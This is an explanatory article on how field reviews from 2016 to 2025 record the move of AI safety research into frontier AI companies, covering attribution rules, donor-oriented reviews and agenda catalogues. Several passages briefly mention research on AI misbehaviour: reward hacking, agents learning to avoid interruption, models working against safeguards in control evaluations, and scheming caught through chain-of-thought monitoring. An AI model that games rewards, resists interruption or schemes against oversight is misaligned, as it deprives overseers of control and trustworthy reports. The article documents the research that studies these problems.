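# The move of AI safety research into frontier AI companies, as field reviews record it

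## What the field reviews are and how they credit work to institutions

Technical AI safety is research meant to keep AI systems from causing large unintended harm. Some researchers try to make models follow instructions or hold acceptable values. Some try to work out what is going on inside a model, which is called interpretability. Others test models for dangerous abilities, or look for ways to get useful work out of a model that nobody fully trusts. Laws, standards and treaties belong to a separate field, AI policy. Authors draw the boundaries of technical AI safety slightly differently. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field by the consultancy Arb Research, also leaves out computer security and deliberate misuse.

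Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models, and surveys of safety research often discuss three of them. OpenAI started in San Francisco in December 2015. Google DeepMind grew out of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 and Google later bought. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff, several of them from OpenAI's safety team, founded Anthropic in 2021.

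Plenty of AI safety research happens outside the frontier AI companies. The oldest nonprofit is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, founded in 2000 and known for mathematical work on how an ideal agent would reason. Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, also in Berkeley, both began in 2021. The best-known university group is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at UC Berkeley in 2016. Other academics, such as Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger, run their own labs with a handful of students. Government institutes are the most recent to join the field. The British and Canadian ones both pay for outside research, and Arb Research lists them among the funders of work on removing dangerous knowledge from trained models.

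Since 2016, a few people have tried to keep track of AI safety research by reading each year's public output and recording who is doing what. Their field reviews are the closest thing the field has to a running record. These informal reviews mostly appeared as long posts on forums where safety researchers talk to one another, and none was published in a journal.

Larks, a pseudonymous author, wrote the first series, one review a year from 2016 to 2021. In *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks said the aim was to help potential donors understand the landscape, and the 2019 edition Larks compared the job to that of a securities analyst and of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. Larks therefore took each organisation in turn, judged what it had produced that year and compared this with its budget.

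Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland wrote *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022) because they thought there was no good account of who was working on what, and why. It summarises each group's approach and gives their opinion of it. The document took about 75 hours, and Larsen wrote about 85% of it, mostly during a summer research training programme. They warned that they knew little about the academic work and had included only a few academics.

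The "shallow reviews" began the next year. Gavin Leech and colleagues (2023) indexed every active line of work they could find, so that researchers could look up what had become of an idea and who else was pursuing it. They said that guiding donations, Larks's main purpose, was not theirs. The second edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, was by technicalities, Stag and colleagues, three of whom use their forum names. Arb Research produced the third with funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

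| Review | Author | Purpose | Unit of analysis | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual literature reviews (six editions) | Larks | Help donors compare organisations | Organisation | 2016 to 2021, about a year per edition |
| Overview of technical alignment | Larsen and Lifland | Explain what each group does and why | Organisation, academic lab or single project | Snapshot of mid-2022 |
| Shallow review, 2023 | Leech and colleagues | Index active work for people in the field | Research agenda | Work under way in 2023 |
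| Shallow review, 2024 | technicalities and colleagues | Update the index | Research agenda | 2024 |
| Shallow review, 2025 | Arb Research | Help readers look up work, and newcomers find their way | Research agenda, after a set of company entries | 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025 |

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early October 2026, but the series may not have lapsed. The 2025 edition ran to the end of November, so the next one, on the same schedule, would not be due until about December. Its authors have also talked about replacing the yearly post with something that updates in real time.

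Most other overviews sort the field by idea, so they are little use for tracking institutions. Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, for example, concentrates on articles with some conceptual insight and mostly leaves out papers whose main contribution was a better score on a metric. An estimate of how much companies contribute based on this review would partly reflect Shah's choice of papers.

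The two units of analysis in the table serve different readers. Larks used organisations because donors need a recipient for their money. The shallow reviews use the research agenda, a line of work with shared methods and aims, because researchers looking for collaborators care more about the problem. Arb Research describes the relation between agendas, papers and organisations as "many-to-many": one agenda may span papers from several institutions, and one institution may work on a dozen agendas. Some agendas are closely coordinated, like Anthropic's effort to trace the circuits inside neural networks. Others have no leader. The largest of these is iterative alignment, Arb Research's name for improving a model's behaviour by repeatedly adjusting its outputs in training. Many people who do this work may not think of it as part of an agenda.

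### What "moving into companies" can mean

People who say that safety research has moved into the companies may mean that company staff write a larger share of the papers, that a larger share of the researchers work there, or that the companies have more influence over what everyone else studies. Reviewers estimate the number of researchers in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half time count as one. Any of these changes can happen without the others, though they often happen together.

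In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 40 work at companies and everyone writes one paper a year alone. The companies then have 40% of the researchers and 40% of the papers. If they hire 60 newcomers to the field for work that isn't published, their share of researchers rises to 62.5% (100 of 160), while their share of papers stays at 40%. If they instead hire nobody, but their 40 researchers each start publishing two papers a year, their share of papers rises to about 57% (80 of 140) with the same 40% of the researchers.

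Companies' influence can grow even when both of those figures stay the same. Arb Research's entry on model specifications (written statements of how a model should behave) gives two example techniques, Constitutional AI from Anthropic and deliberative alignment from OpenAI. A university group that publishes improvements to either technique raises the universities' share of papers, even though a company developed the original technique.

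A topic first credited to one organisation can also become a general entry later. In 2023 Leech and colleagues listed "control evaluations" under Redwood Research and guessed that about ten people were working on them. These evaluations test whether safeguards would hold if a model were deliberately working against them. Two years later, control had a general entry with no organisation in its title and 22 listed outputs. Redwood, a small nonprofit, had made control a recognised subject while never employing more than a small fraction of the field.

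Influence is harder to measure than papers or staff, which can at least in principle be counted. It has to be inferred indirectly, from which methods outsiders adopt, whose models they run their experiments on, and who pays them.

### Attribution rules

Safety papers often have authors at several institutions, so calculating the share that comes from companies requires an attribution rule, meaning a rule for crediting such a paper to one or more of those institutions. Three rules are common. The first counts a paper as company work if any author is at a company. The second uses only the affiliation of the first author, who in machine learning has usually done most of the work. The third divides credit equally among the authors, so a paper with one company author out of four counts as a quarter of a company paper.

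Four imaginary papers show how the crediting rules differ. Paper A has three authors, all at companies. Paper B has one company author and three outsiders, with an outsider first. Paper C has four outsiders. Paper D has two of each, with an outsider first.

| Paper | Company authors | Outside authors | Any company author | First author | Fraction of authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
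| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Company share | | | 75% | 25% | about 44% |

The fractional figure is the average of the last column, 1.75 divided by 4. Pooling all fifteen authors instead of averaging paper by paper lowers it to 6 in 15, or 40%, because paper A has fewer authors than the rest. So for the same four papers, it is true that companies are involved in three quarters of the research and also that they lead a quarter of it. These figures can mislead when someone quotes one without its counting rule or compares it with an earlier figure that used a different rule.

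A trend can also depend on the rule. Suppose one of paper C's authors, though not the first, takes a job at OpenAI before the paper comes out and lists it as their affiliation. The company share rises from 75% to 100% by the any-author rule and from 44% to 50% by fractions, but stays at 25% by first author. If the first author had moved instead, the first-author share would have doubled to 50%. The research is the same in every case, and the author who moved may well have done all of it at the old job.

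Real papers resemble B and D. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions that tests whether language models repeat popular misconceptions, has three authors: Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans. Hilton was at OpenAI, and Lin and Evans had ties to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The paper counts as a company paper under the any-author rule and as an Oxford paper under the first-author rule. The fractional rule credits a third of it to OpenAI.

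Larks's series in effect uses the first-author rule. It discusses each paper in the section for the first author's organisation, notes which other organisations took part, and puts only a cross-reference in their sections. *TruthfulQA* therefore appears under the Future of Humanity Institute. This suits donors, who want to know which group drove the work, but a reader who counts the papers discussed in the OpenAI section will undercount those that OpenAI staff helped to write.

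Larsen and Lifland's summary table has 24 rows, one for each organisation, lab or project, and does not assign papers to institutions. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic have one row each, but that 12.5% is not a useful measure of the companies' share of the work because the rows differ so much in size. DeepMind, with more than a thousand employees, has one row, and so does an approach that Larsen and Lifland describe as roughly one person's summer project.

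That summer project shows what happens when reviews list work by agenda. Its idea was to have a model reason in ordinary language, so that people could read the reasoning and catch bad intentions. In 2022 the table listed it under its own name, externalized reasoning oversight. A year later, Leech and colleagues listed it with "Anthropic" in front. By 2025, Arb Research had an entry on the closely related idea of monitoring a model's chain of thought, and the names under it included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and outside the companies. Something clearly moved, but the headings don't show whether it was a person, a body of work or just an idea that several companies liked.

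Leech and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that they did not distinguish between huge labs, lone researchers and loose networks of people on similar problems. They suggested their estimates of funding and staff as a rough substitute. The 2025 edition again credits work to institutions, opening with entries for the companies, including separate lists of outputs for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, before it turns to the agendas. But work and people can appear in more than one place, so adding up the lists will count some work twice. The entry on reverse-engineering neural networks names eleven researchers without affiliations, and two of them also appear in the company entries, Chris Olah under Anthropic and Leo Gao under OpenAI. Calculating a company share from this edition requires going back to the papers, removing the duplicates and looking up where each author worked.

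Even then, the denominator for the company share is uncertain, because the reviewers chose what to read. Leech and colleagues did not search for academics who do relevant work without calling it alignment, and Larsen and Lifland covered few academics. These gaps undercount work done outside companies and so inflate the company share. Leaving out unpublished work has the opposite effect, since much of it is probably from companies, which have commercial reasons to keep results private. The 2023 index left out secret research, and Arb Research used only public information and acknowledged being off by an unknown factor as a result. Nobody has measured either gap well enough to say which is larger.

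## Reviews written for donors, 2016 to 2021

Larks wrote for people with modest sums to give away, so Larks compared each organisation's output with its budget and looked at how much money it had left. The early editions ended with Larks's own donation choices. Larks wrote these in rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along, so that readers could make up their own minds first.

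The judging was subjective because nobody can directly measure how much a paper reduces the risk from AI, whereas GiveWell can estimate how many years of life a health charity saves. Larks asked what each paper added, and whether AI researchers with no particular interest in safety would have written something like it anyway.

Judging organizations by papers per dollar would have given odd results. In the 2017 edition, Larks discussed six papers from MIRI and six from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group that studies threats from nuclear war to AI. MIRI had spent roughly $1.9 million that year and GCRI about $117,000, so by that measure GCRI was sixteen times as productive. Larks was struck by how much GCRI did with so little money, but thought that hardly anyone else would do MIRI's work if MIRI stopped, and gave to both.

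To see how urgently an organisation needed money, Larks estimated how many years it could keep going. The 2018 edition gives the formula:

years of reserves = (cash and grants) ÷ (next year's budget − annual funding already committed)

AI Impacts, a small Berkeley group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, had just over $400,000 and planned to spend about $360,000 in 2019, so its money would last a little over a year. At its 2018 rate of about $90,000 a year, the same money would have lasted more than four years. How long an organisation's money would last therefore depended heavily on how fast it hoped to grow.

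### How the method treated companies

This arithmetic does not work for a team inside a company. DeepMind's safety researchers had no reserves of their own, and donors could not add to their budget. Larks wrote in 2018 that individuals would struggle to support them because DeepMind was part of Google, and said much the same about OpenAI, which already had plenty of money. This advice left nonprofits and universities as the places to donate, though Larks added that both companies could be excellent places to apply for a job.

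The reviews also gave company research less attention than a general survey would have. A reader of the 2018 edition asked why it left out Distill, an online journal known for its articles on interpretability. Larks said there was no principled reason. The subject was not really Larks's field, and time had run out, "especially for work produced outside donate-able organizations". Most of Distill's contributors had Google affiliations, so the review left out company research largely because nobody could donate to it.

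Larks also gave a university group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), only a brief write-up in 2017, explaining that it was not looking for more funding. A year later CHAI had room for more money, and Larks reviewed it in detail, discussing ten of its papers, up from two. Much of that increase must have come from Larks looking harder.

Organisations that wanted donations also had a reason to make sure Larks missed none of their work. In 2018 Larks sent drafts of their sections to ten of them, none of them OpenAI or a Google team. When the review appeared, the director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied with a list of 14 more publications by its researchers. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) asked to be left out in 2017, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative had Larks delete its section after the 2018 edition was published.

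Replaceability, meaning whether others would do the same work anyway, also counted against companies. Larks thought MIRI's mathematics did very well on this test. In 2016, Larks called MIRI's plan to do more machine learning possibly a mistake, since ordinary machine learning researchers could do that work, but conceded that they mostly hadn't. Larks was also wary of papers that made current systems a bit safer without addressing the larger problems, because they probably sped up the arrival of dangerous AI. There were many such papers in 2017, which Larks declined to name. Larks thought the safety of self-driving cars should be left to companies, since they had every incentive to solve it themselves.

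These rules are reasonable for a donor, but they make the company share in the series smaller than a neutral reading of the same literature would. The size of the error varies from year to year with how much space Larks gave the companies.

### 2016 and the papers that companies helped to write

The first edition covered about a dozen groups. MIRI and FHI got long sections covering eight pieces of work each. OpenAI, then a year old, got three sentences. Larks said that it reportedly had $1 billion in pledges, doubted that further donations were best spent there, and promised a longer section in any second edition. DeepMind had no section and appeared only as the employer of some co-authors. Larks decided to give to MIRI and FHI, leaning towards MIRI, and to give a smaller sum to GCRI.

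Yet the paper that Larks called arguably the best of the year came largely from companies. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others, described safety problems that machine learning researchers could start on straight away. One is reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Another is scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when checking everything it does would take too much human time. The paper also covers side effects, safe exploration, and how systems behave in conditions unlike those they trained in. Three of its six authors were at Google Brain, Google's other AI research group at the time, one was at OpenAI, and the remaining two were at Stanford and Berkeley.

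Larks was unsure where to put the paper. In the OpenAI section, Larks cites it as an example of OpenAI's good work, but later lists it among "other papers" and says that none of the organisations under review had published it. Neither placement improved the standing of any group that a reader might fund, although two thirds of its authors, including the first, were at companies.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) is a similar case. It is about designing a learning system that people can interrupt without it learning to avoid or seek out interruptions. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind is the first author and Stuart Armstrong of FHI is the second. Larks discussed it in the FHI section as one of Armstrong's two notable papers of the year, although the series usually follows the first author. Larks also mentioned Orseau and wrote that collaborations of this kind with leading AI researchers were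 incredibly valuable.

Larks's list of the five most valuable papers of 2016 includes both of these. The other three are mathematical papers wholly or partly from MIRI: one on how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, one on how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate, and one on agents that have to reason about other agents like themselves. Jan Leike, who was lead author on the last paper, had since joined DeepMind.

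The mathematical and philosophical part of the field started outside the companies. MIRI had worked on it since 2000 and FHI since 2005, years before any of today's frontier AI companies existed. It is harder to say where the machine learning part started. CHAI's founders at Berkeley were already studying how a machine could learn what a person wants, with no company involved, and Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford. But people at Google and OpenAI helped write the document that set out the problems, and by the end of 2017 Larks knew of about 95 papers on them. If companies now produce most of the machine learning work on safety, they have grown from a share that was already substantial.

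### 2017

The longer section on OpenAI never appeared. Larks had less time that year because of a busy day job. The second edition had full sections on MIRI, GCRI, CSER and AI Impacts, a short one on CHAI, and a few lines about FHI because of its request. It put company research under "related work by other parties", near the end.

In a review for donors, Larks gave *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, a paragraph in the miscellaneous section and called it possibly the best thing of the year. In the experiments, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated agent and said which they preferred. The researchers trained a model to predict those choices, then trained the agent to do what the model predicted people would like. The method worked much better than Larks had expected. OpenAI later used a descendant of it to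 train ChatGPT, and much of what Arb Research now files under iterative alignment goes back to it.

Larks also wrote that DeepMind continued to "churn out impressive research", some of it relevant to safety, and named two papers. The whole edition covers three papers from OpenAI and DeepMind combined, and six from MIRI. Larks donated significant sums to MIRI and GCRI and a much smaller one to AI Impacts.

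### 2018, when the companies got their own sections

In the third edition, Larks read more widely and gave OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain a section each. Larks did not publish totals, so the counts below are tallies of the pieces that Larks named in the first three editions as each organisation's output for the year. They exclude lists of papers that an organisation's staff had only co-authored.

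| Organisation | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| FHI | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| CHAI | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| GCRI | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| CSER | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 1 | No section | 5 |
| DeepMind | No section | No section | 8 |
| Google Brain | No section | No section | 3 |

The only piece counted for OpenAI in 2016 is *Concrete Problems*, which Larks also credited to nobody. The figures include both formal papers and blog posts, and one of CSER's eight pieces is a modification for the computer game *Civilization V* that adds superintelligence research.

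The count of company pieces rose from one to sixteen in two years, mostly because Larks changed which organisations got a heading. DeepMind was also publishing safety research in 2016 and 2017, but Larks hadn't given it one. The organisation sections for 2018 list 73 pieces in total, 22% of them from the three company groups. Their share of technical AI safety work alone would be higher, because the total includes work by GCRI and CSER on asteroids, nuclear war and how to fund science.

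Larks's opinions of the papers are more informative than the number of them. In 2018 Larks called seven papers excellent. One is a philosophy paper about altruists and risk, and another is a huge online survey of how people think a self-driving car should choose whom to save. Of the five on technical AI safety, two came from FHI, two from OpenAI and one from DeepMind. Companies therefore produced three of the five technical papers Larks most admired, though Larks told donors in the same edition to look elsewhere.

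The two OpenAI papers are about how people might supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two systems to argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, which would make honesty the winning strategy. In the other paper, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed breaking a hard task into smaller ones that a person can judge with the system's help, then using those judgements to train the system further. Larks thought the experiments would have been clearer with an actual person involved.

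DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2018) presents small test environments in which a learning system can fail in known ways, such as resisting interruption or causing side effects. Larks hoped it would one day seem odd for a machine learning paper not to report results on them. But of the papers that had cited it by then, Larks found only one that used the environments.

Nothing in the write-ups suggests that Larks thought less of research because a company paid for it. In the decision at the end, Larks wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and the Australian National University had done good work, but that relatively small donors could not meaningfully support any of them. Larks gave to CHAI and GCRI instead.

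It makes sense to treat OpenAI as a frontier AI company throughout the table, since it was already trying to build the most capable systems when Larks described it as a startup charity in 2018. It was then a nonprofit, but it set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that summer. Sorting organisations by legal form would put OpenAI's five pieces from 2018 with the nonprofits and its papers from later years with the companies. Part of the field would then appear to move into industry in 2019, even though the same researchers were still working at OpenAI.

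### MIRI stops publishing

MIRI's four pieces in 2018 were all blog posts or series of posts. That November, it announced a policy of nondisclosure by default, under which "most results discovered within MIRI" would stay internal. It would publish a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because it expected a particular benefit for safety. Larks had understood a year earlier that MIRI would do some secret research alongside its existing programmes, but had not expected nearly all of those programmes to become secret.

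Larks had already had trouble reviewing research that was unpublished or not properly written up. In 2016 CSER had no published research on its website, several years after its founding. It told Larks that it had papers in peer review and could not share them yet. Larks was disappointed and urged it to publish without waiting for the journals. In 2017 MIRI listed posts on its own research forum among its main achievements. Larks thought they looked interesting but held off reviewing them until MIRI wrote them up properly, and worried that MIRI's work was becoming hard for outsiders to judge. These earlier problems came from delay and format, whereas MIRI's 2018 policy was a decision to withhold research.

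Larks took seriously the argument that some safety research might be better left unpublished because it could also help people build more powerful AI. If donors paid only for work they could read, researchers would have a reason to reveal dangerous results or avoid risky subjects.

A donor who pays for work that outsiders cannot see has to trust the group doing it, and there are less flattering reasons to publish nothing. The group may have failed to find anything, enjoy believing that it has exciting secrets, or be doing something bad and not want to get caught. Larks did not accuse MIRI of any of these, and said that the same doubts about trust applied to many other organisations. Hiding the best work could also make the field look unproductive to people thinking of joining it.

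Larks considered two ways to reassure donors about MIRI's secret work. Large donors could read it and vouch for it to small ones, but MIRI had not told Larks of any such arrangement. Employees might also leak news of misconduct while keeping dangerous results secret. Larks found neither idea sufficient. MIRI expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019 and had about a year and a half of expenses in reserve. Larks had given to MIRI for many years, but wrote that it was impossible to do so "in good faith" without more disclosure.

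The argument continued under the 2019 edition, where Larks added that many talented, reclusive teams in history had spent years on pointless work. One commenter replied that hardly anyone had checked MIRI's research when it was public, and that the few independent researchers who had engaged with it mostly said they didn't see how it would work out. Another commenter, whose own research had MIRI funding and was mostly public, said donors can judge an organisation by what it does publish, just as sensible donors don't reject a charity merely for having overheads.

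The second reply is fair, but it helps only if an organisation still publishes enough to judge. The first overlooks MIRI's own history, which shows that a single public paper can change a funder's mind even when most of the others go unread. Open Philanthropy had taken a poor view of MIRI's earlier research. *Logical Induction* (2016), MIRI's paper on unproven mathematical statements, then impressed one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers, and largely for that reason the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

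In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI similarly said that it expected to publish less in the usual way because of safety and security concerns. Larks noticed the parallel with MIRI and otherwise praised the charter. Larks could not penalize OpenAI, having no donation to withhold from it. A donor's review has very little influence on a company that stops publishing, though it can put pressure on a nonprofit that does so.

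### 2019 to 2021

From 2019 Larks tagged each paper by subject, with labels such as "ValueLearning", "Amplification" and "Politics". The tags let a reader follow a topic across organisations and separate technical work from the rest, most clearly at FHI.

FHI's section in the 2020 edition discusses 23 pieces. Larks tagged most of them as strategy, forecasting, politics or other non-technical work. Six are technical, and five of those had a co-author at a company, four from DeepMind and one from OpenAI. FHI's section in 2018 had four technical papers, and Larks noted no company co-author on any of them.

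These numbers are small, and one of the five fits only loosely. Chi Nguyen, then at FHI, wrote it to explain Paul Christiano's research programme, and Christiano, then at OpenAI, added comments in the text. Two others are linked to DeepMind through Marcus Hutter, an ANU professor who had joined the company in 2019, and would have been purely academic papers a year or two earlier. Tom Everitt co-wrote another, and the 2018 edition had already reported his move from ANU to DeepMind.

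Still, a review organised by institution can miss the move of research into companies. All six pieces appeared under an Oxford institute, so a reader who counted by section would have credited none of them to the companies. By 2020, much of the technical safety research that looked like university work was partly company research too.

In the same edition, Larks reported that Rohin Shah, who wrote a widely read weekly newsletter about alignment papers, was leaving CHAI for DeepMind, "unfortunately for CHAI, but probably fortunately for the world". Larks also warned that the sections on academic groups covered only a sample. The review would include all the work of a small organisation that produced one report, but CHAI and its associates wrote far more than Larks could discuss. The counts therefore understate the output of the most prolific groups, whether at universities or companies.

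*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, made an explicit argument about what should be left to companies. It discussed whether outside researchers should worry less about getting a single AI system to do what a single user wants, since firms need to solve that problem anyway to make money. By this argument, research on how many systems and many people interact is less likely to be profitable, so it needs more attention from everyone else. Larks had applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. If it is right, one would expect companies to do a growing share of the research on controlling individual systems, and the main concern is whether anyone is working on the rest.

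Readers valued the series for more than its donation advice. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* praised Larks for the amount of reading and for drawing general conclusions about where the research was heading. The moderators who promoted the 2019 edition on the forum LessWrong called it one of the most comprehensive bibliographies in the field.

The last edition, in December 2021, again had separate sections for OpenAI and DeepMind. According to Longterm Wiki's *2021 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, the edition also covered groups that worked on governance, policy and other global risks, so the companies' share of all entries would understate their role, as the 2018 figure does. Some company work again appeared under FHI, including *TruthfulQA*, which had an OpenAI co-author, and a paper on learning by imitation, which had a DeepMind co-author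 and which Larks thought excellent.

Anthropic was in its first year, so a method based on track records had very little evidence to use. Its first alignment paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, came out on 1 December 2021, about three weeks before the review. Since the 2017 edition, Larks had argued that the newer an organisation is, the more of its funding should come from people who know it well, and that less expert donors can take over as it matures.

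### Why the series ended

Larks announced in August 2022 that there would be no more editions, partly because of conflicts of interest and the growth of large donors. Every edition had included about a page of disclosures. Larks had been a summer fellow at MIRI, had once applied for a job at FHI, and by 2018 had personal friends at ten of the organisations under review, including OpenAI and DeepMind.

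Because of large donors, a reader with a few thousand dollars to give had less and less reason to study a long review first. Open Philanthropy made a grant to MIRI in 2017, and in 2018 it granted FHI $13.4 million over three years. CHAI had started with more than $5 million from several funders. Larks observed in 2017 that some of the organisations doing the best work were well funded, and in 2018 that growth in both money and researchers made things harder for individual donors.

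In a later comment, Larks also said that the reviews had become a huge amount of somewhat painful work, and that it was never clear how many people they helped. They got plenty of upvotes, but so did posts that took much less effort. Someone replied offering to pay for reports on 2022 and 2023, but none seem to have followed.

The series stopped before covering 2022, the year in which Anthropic became a major producer of safety research. That year, OpenAI published its paper on InstructGPT, which used human feedback to make a language model follow instructions, and released ChatGPT. Anthropic published Constitutional AI at the end of its first full year of research. Larsen and Lifland described that summer what each group was trying to do, but they didn't go through the year's papers, and the first shallow review covered work under way in 2023. As a result, no annual review assesses Anthropic's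 2022 papers next to those of OpenAI, DeepMind and groups outside the companies.

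## Catalogues of research agendas, 2022 to 2025

When Larks stopped assessing each organisation's papers, nobody took over. The next overviews focused more on what researchers were trying to do and whether it could work. As a result, most organisations disappeared from the headings over three years.

Larsen and Lifland's 2022 table mostly lists organisations, but each row also gives the problem the group was working on and summarises its approach. A few rows, such as "Selection Theorems", are named after an idea instead of a group. OpenAI was working on scalable oversight, or supervising AI on work that people can't reliably check by themselves. It planned to train models on human feedback, use AI to help people give better feedback, and eventually have AI systems do much of the alignment research. Ought, which had ten employees, was working on the same problem by supervising how a model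 reached its answer instead of just the answer. The difference in the two organisations' resources would matter to a donor, but a researcher could compare them as two approaches to the same problem.

In the table, Larsen and Lifland put OpenAI at 30 alignment researchers and 100 people working on capabilities, and DeepMind's two alignment teams at 20 to 25 people. They guessed, with a question mark, that Anthropic had about 35 technical staff, and didn't separate out safety researchers. Redwood had 12 to 15 research staff, MIRI had 11, and CHAI had about 20 people. So by mid-2022 OpenAI's alignment group was probably bigger than any nonprofit or university group in the table, while DeepMind's was about the same size as CHAI.

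Larsen, an outside reviewer, thought Anthropic's work on training a language model to be helpful, honest and harmless missed the core problems of alignment. He also doubted that its interpretability work would still be useful on much larger models, though he considered the team probably the best placed to find a method that would be. He wished Anthropic would publish less, whereas many people now worry that companies publish too little. He thought its research could also speed up the arrival of stronger models, and that buying time was more valuable than learning a bit more about safety. He suggested that Anthropic could privately share with safety researchers its findings on how performance grows with model size.

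### From organisations to agendas

In 2023 Leech and colleagues sorted research agendas by purpose: understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the safety problem, or developing theory. A typical entry gives a one-sentence summary, a theory of change (how the work is supposed to reduce the danger), the names of some researchers, a few outputs, critiques, funders and an estimate of the number of staff.

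The companies appear in different fields of the entries. Anthropic is in the title of one agenda and the funding line of others, and the lists of names often omit employers. The entry on fully reverse-engineering neural networks gives an estimate of 80 FTEs, with a question mark, for Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, the nonprofit Apollo Research and various smaller groups combined, so the companies' share can't be separated from the rest. The 2022 table was rough, but most of its headcounts were for a single group.

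Most of Leech and colleagues' entries have a line for judging institutions by five criteria from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, including whether the people in charge are trustworthy and whether the organisation is committed to the common good. The line usually contains only a question mark. Leech chose not to score anyone, and said the point was to remind readers how little they often know about each other.

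He was more forthcoming in his editorial, writing that the big labs seemed to be "betting the farm on scalable oversight". He thought this would succeed only if AI abilities improved without huge jumps and models avoided irreversible misgeneralisation. A supervisor who can barely check this year's model may be useless against one that is suddenly far stronger. Irreversible misgeneralisation occurs when a model behaves well in the cases people supervised but badly elsewhere, in a way that nobody can undo.

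This impression had some basis. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team was to build an AI system that could do alignment research, with scalable oversight as a large part of the plan. But in the 2023 staff estimates, Leech and colleagues guessed that about 1,000 people worked on what they called prosaic alignment, the ordinary work of training models to give better answers. That was far higher than any other estimate. Both can be true if the bet describes how companies hoped to handle future systems, while most of their people worked on current ones.

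Leech expected the field as a whole to take a messier approach. People would combine a dozen methods that work on weaker systems, including human feedback, filtered training data and some automated research, and hope that together they would keep working.

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after both its leaders left. The 2024 edition, by technicalities and colleagues, came out that December with about 300 links, up from about 200 the year before. It still divided the work mainly into controlling models and understanding them. In 2025, Arb Research changed the main division to black-box work, on a model's behaviour, and white-box work, on its internals. It also called its agendas "less charisma-based" than before, meaning they depended more on the type of solution and less on who was leading the work.

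The same edition was the first to have a section on "Labs", which put entries for the companies at the front. The agendas listed after them lost many of their institutional labels. As a result, readers can learn more about each company than in any earlier edition, but they have more trouble working out how much of the field's work the companies do.

### The company entries of 2025

Arb Research gives each large Western developer a profile with its legal structure, safety teams, published plans, critics, investors and some outputs.

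| Company | Listed outputs | Public alignment agenda | Safety teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | None | Alignment, Safety Systems, Preparedness and others |
| Google DeepMind | 14 | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Oversight, interpretability, risk assessment, loss of control and others |
| Anthropic | 21 | Several partial documents | Thirteen, from interpretability to model welfare |
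| Meta | 6 | None | "Integrated into" capabilities research, plus two research groups |
| xAI | None listed | Not given | Applied Safety, Model Evaluation |

The "None" for OpenAI means that Arb Research could not find an official account of how the company expects to align systems much stronger than today's. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, but that sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards those abilities require. Arb Research noted that Superalignment had no named successor and pointed readers to the personal views of Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI. In 2022 an outsider could summarise OpenAI's plan in one line of a table, and in 2023 the company had a team named after that plan.

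OpenAI has no official plan, but its entry links to experiments on catching misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning and on training models not to scheme. Anthropic's position is not much clearer. Under Anthropic's agenda, Arb Research lists recommended research directions, a proposal called "bumpers", a checklist, and "an old vague view". Only Google DeepMind has a single document that covers the whole subject.

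The team lists show that the reviewers had to reconstruct some details from outside the companies. The Anthropic entry gives a name in brackets after most teams, but one name has a question mark, and the Safeguards team has a question mark instead of a name.

The critics who appear in all five profiles include Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the companies' safety commitments, and Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote about whether safety-minded people should work at AI companies at all. Arb Research also lists Carlsmith among Anthropic's own people. Every profile except xAI's includes a complaint about underelicitation, which means testing a model without getting its best performance. Such a test can understate the model's dangerous abilities.

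Chinese developers, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral get a few lines each, mostly about how good their models are.

### How the 2025 edition came together

Arb Research collected papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, everything by about 120 safety researchers, a year of posts from two forums, and links from newsletters, conferences and Twitter. This produced more than 2,000 links to papers, posts and organisations, of which about 700 made it into the review. Language models first filtered and sorted the links, because there had become too many to handle by hand. People then went through what was left and reclassified it.

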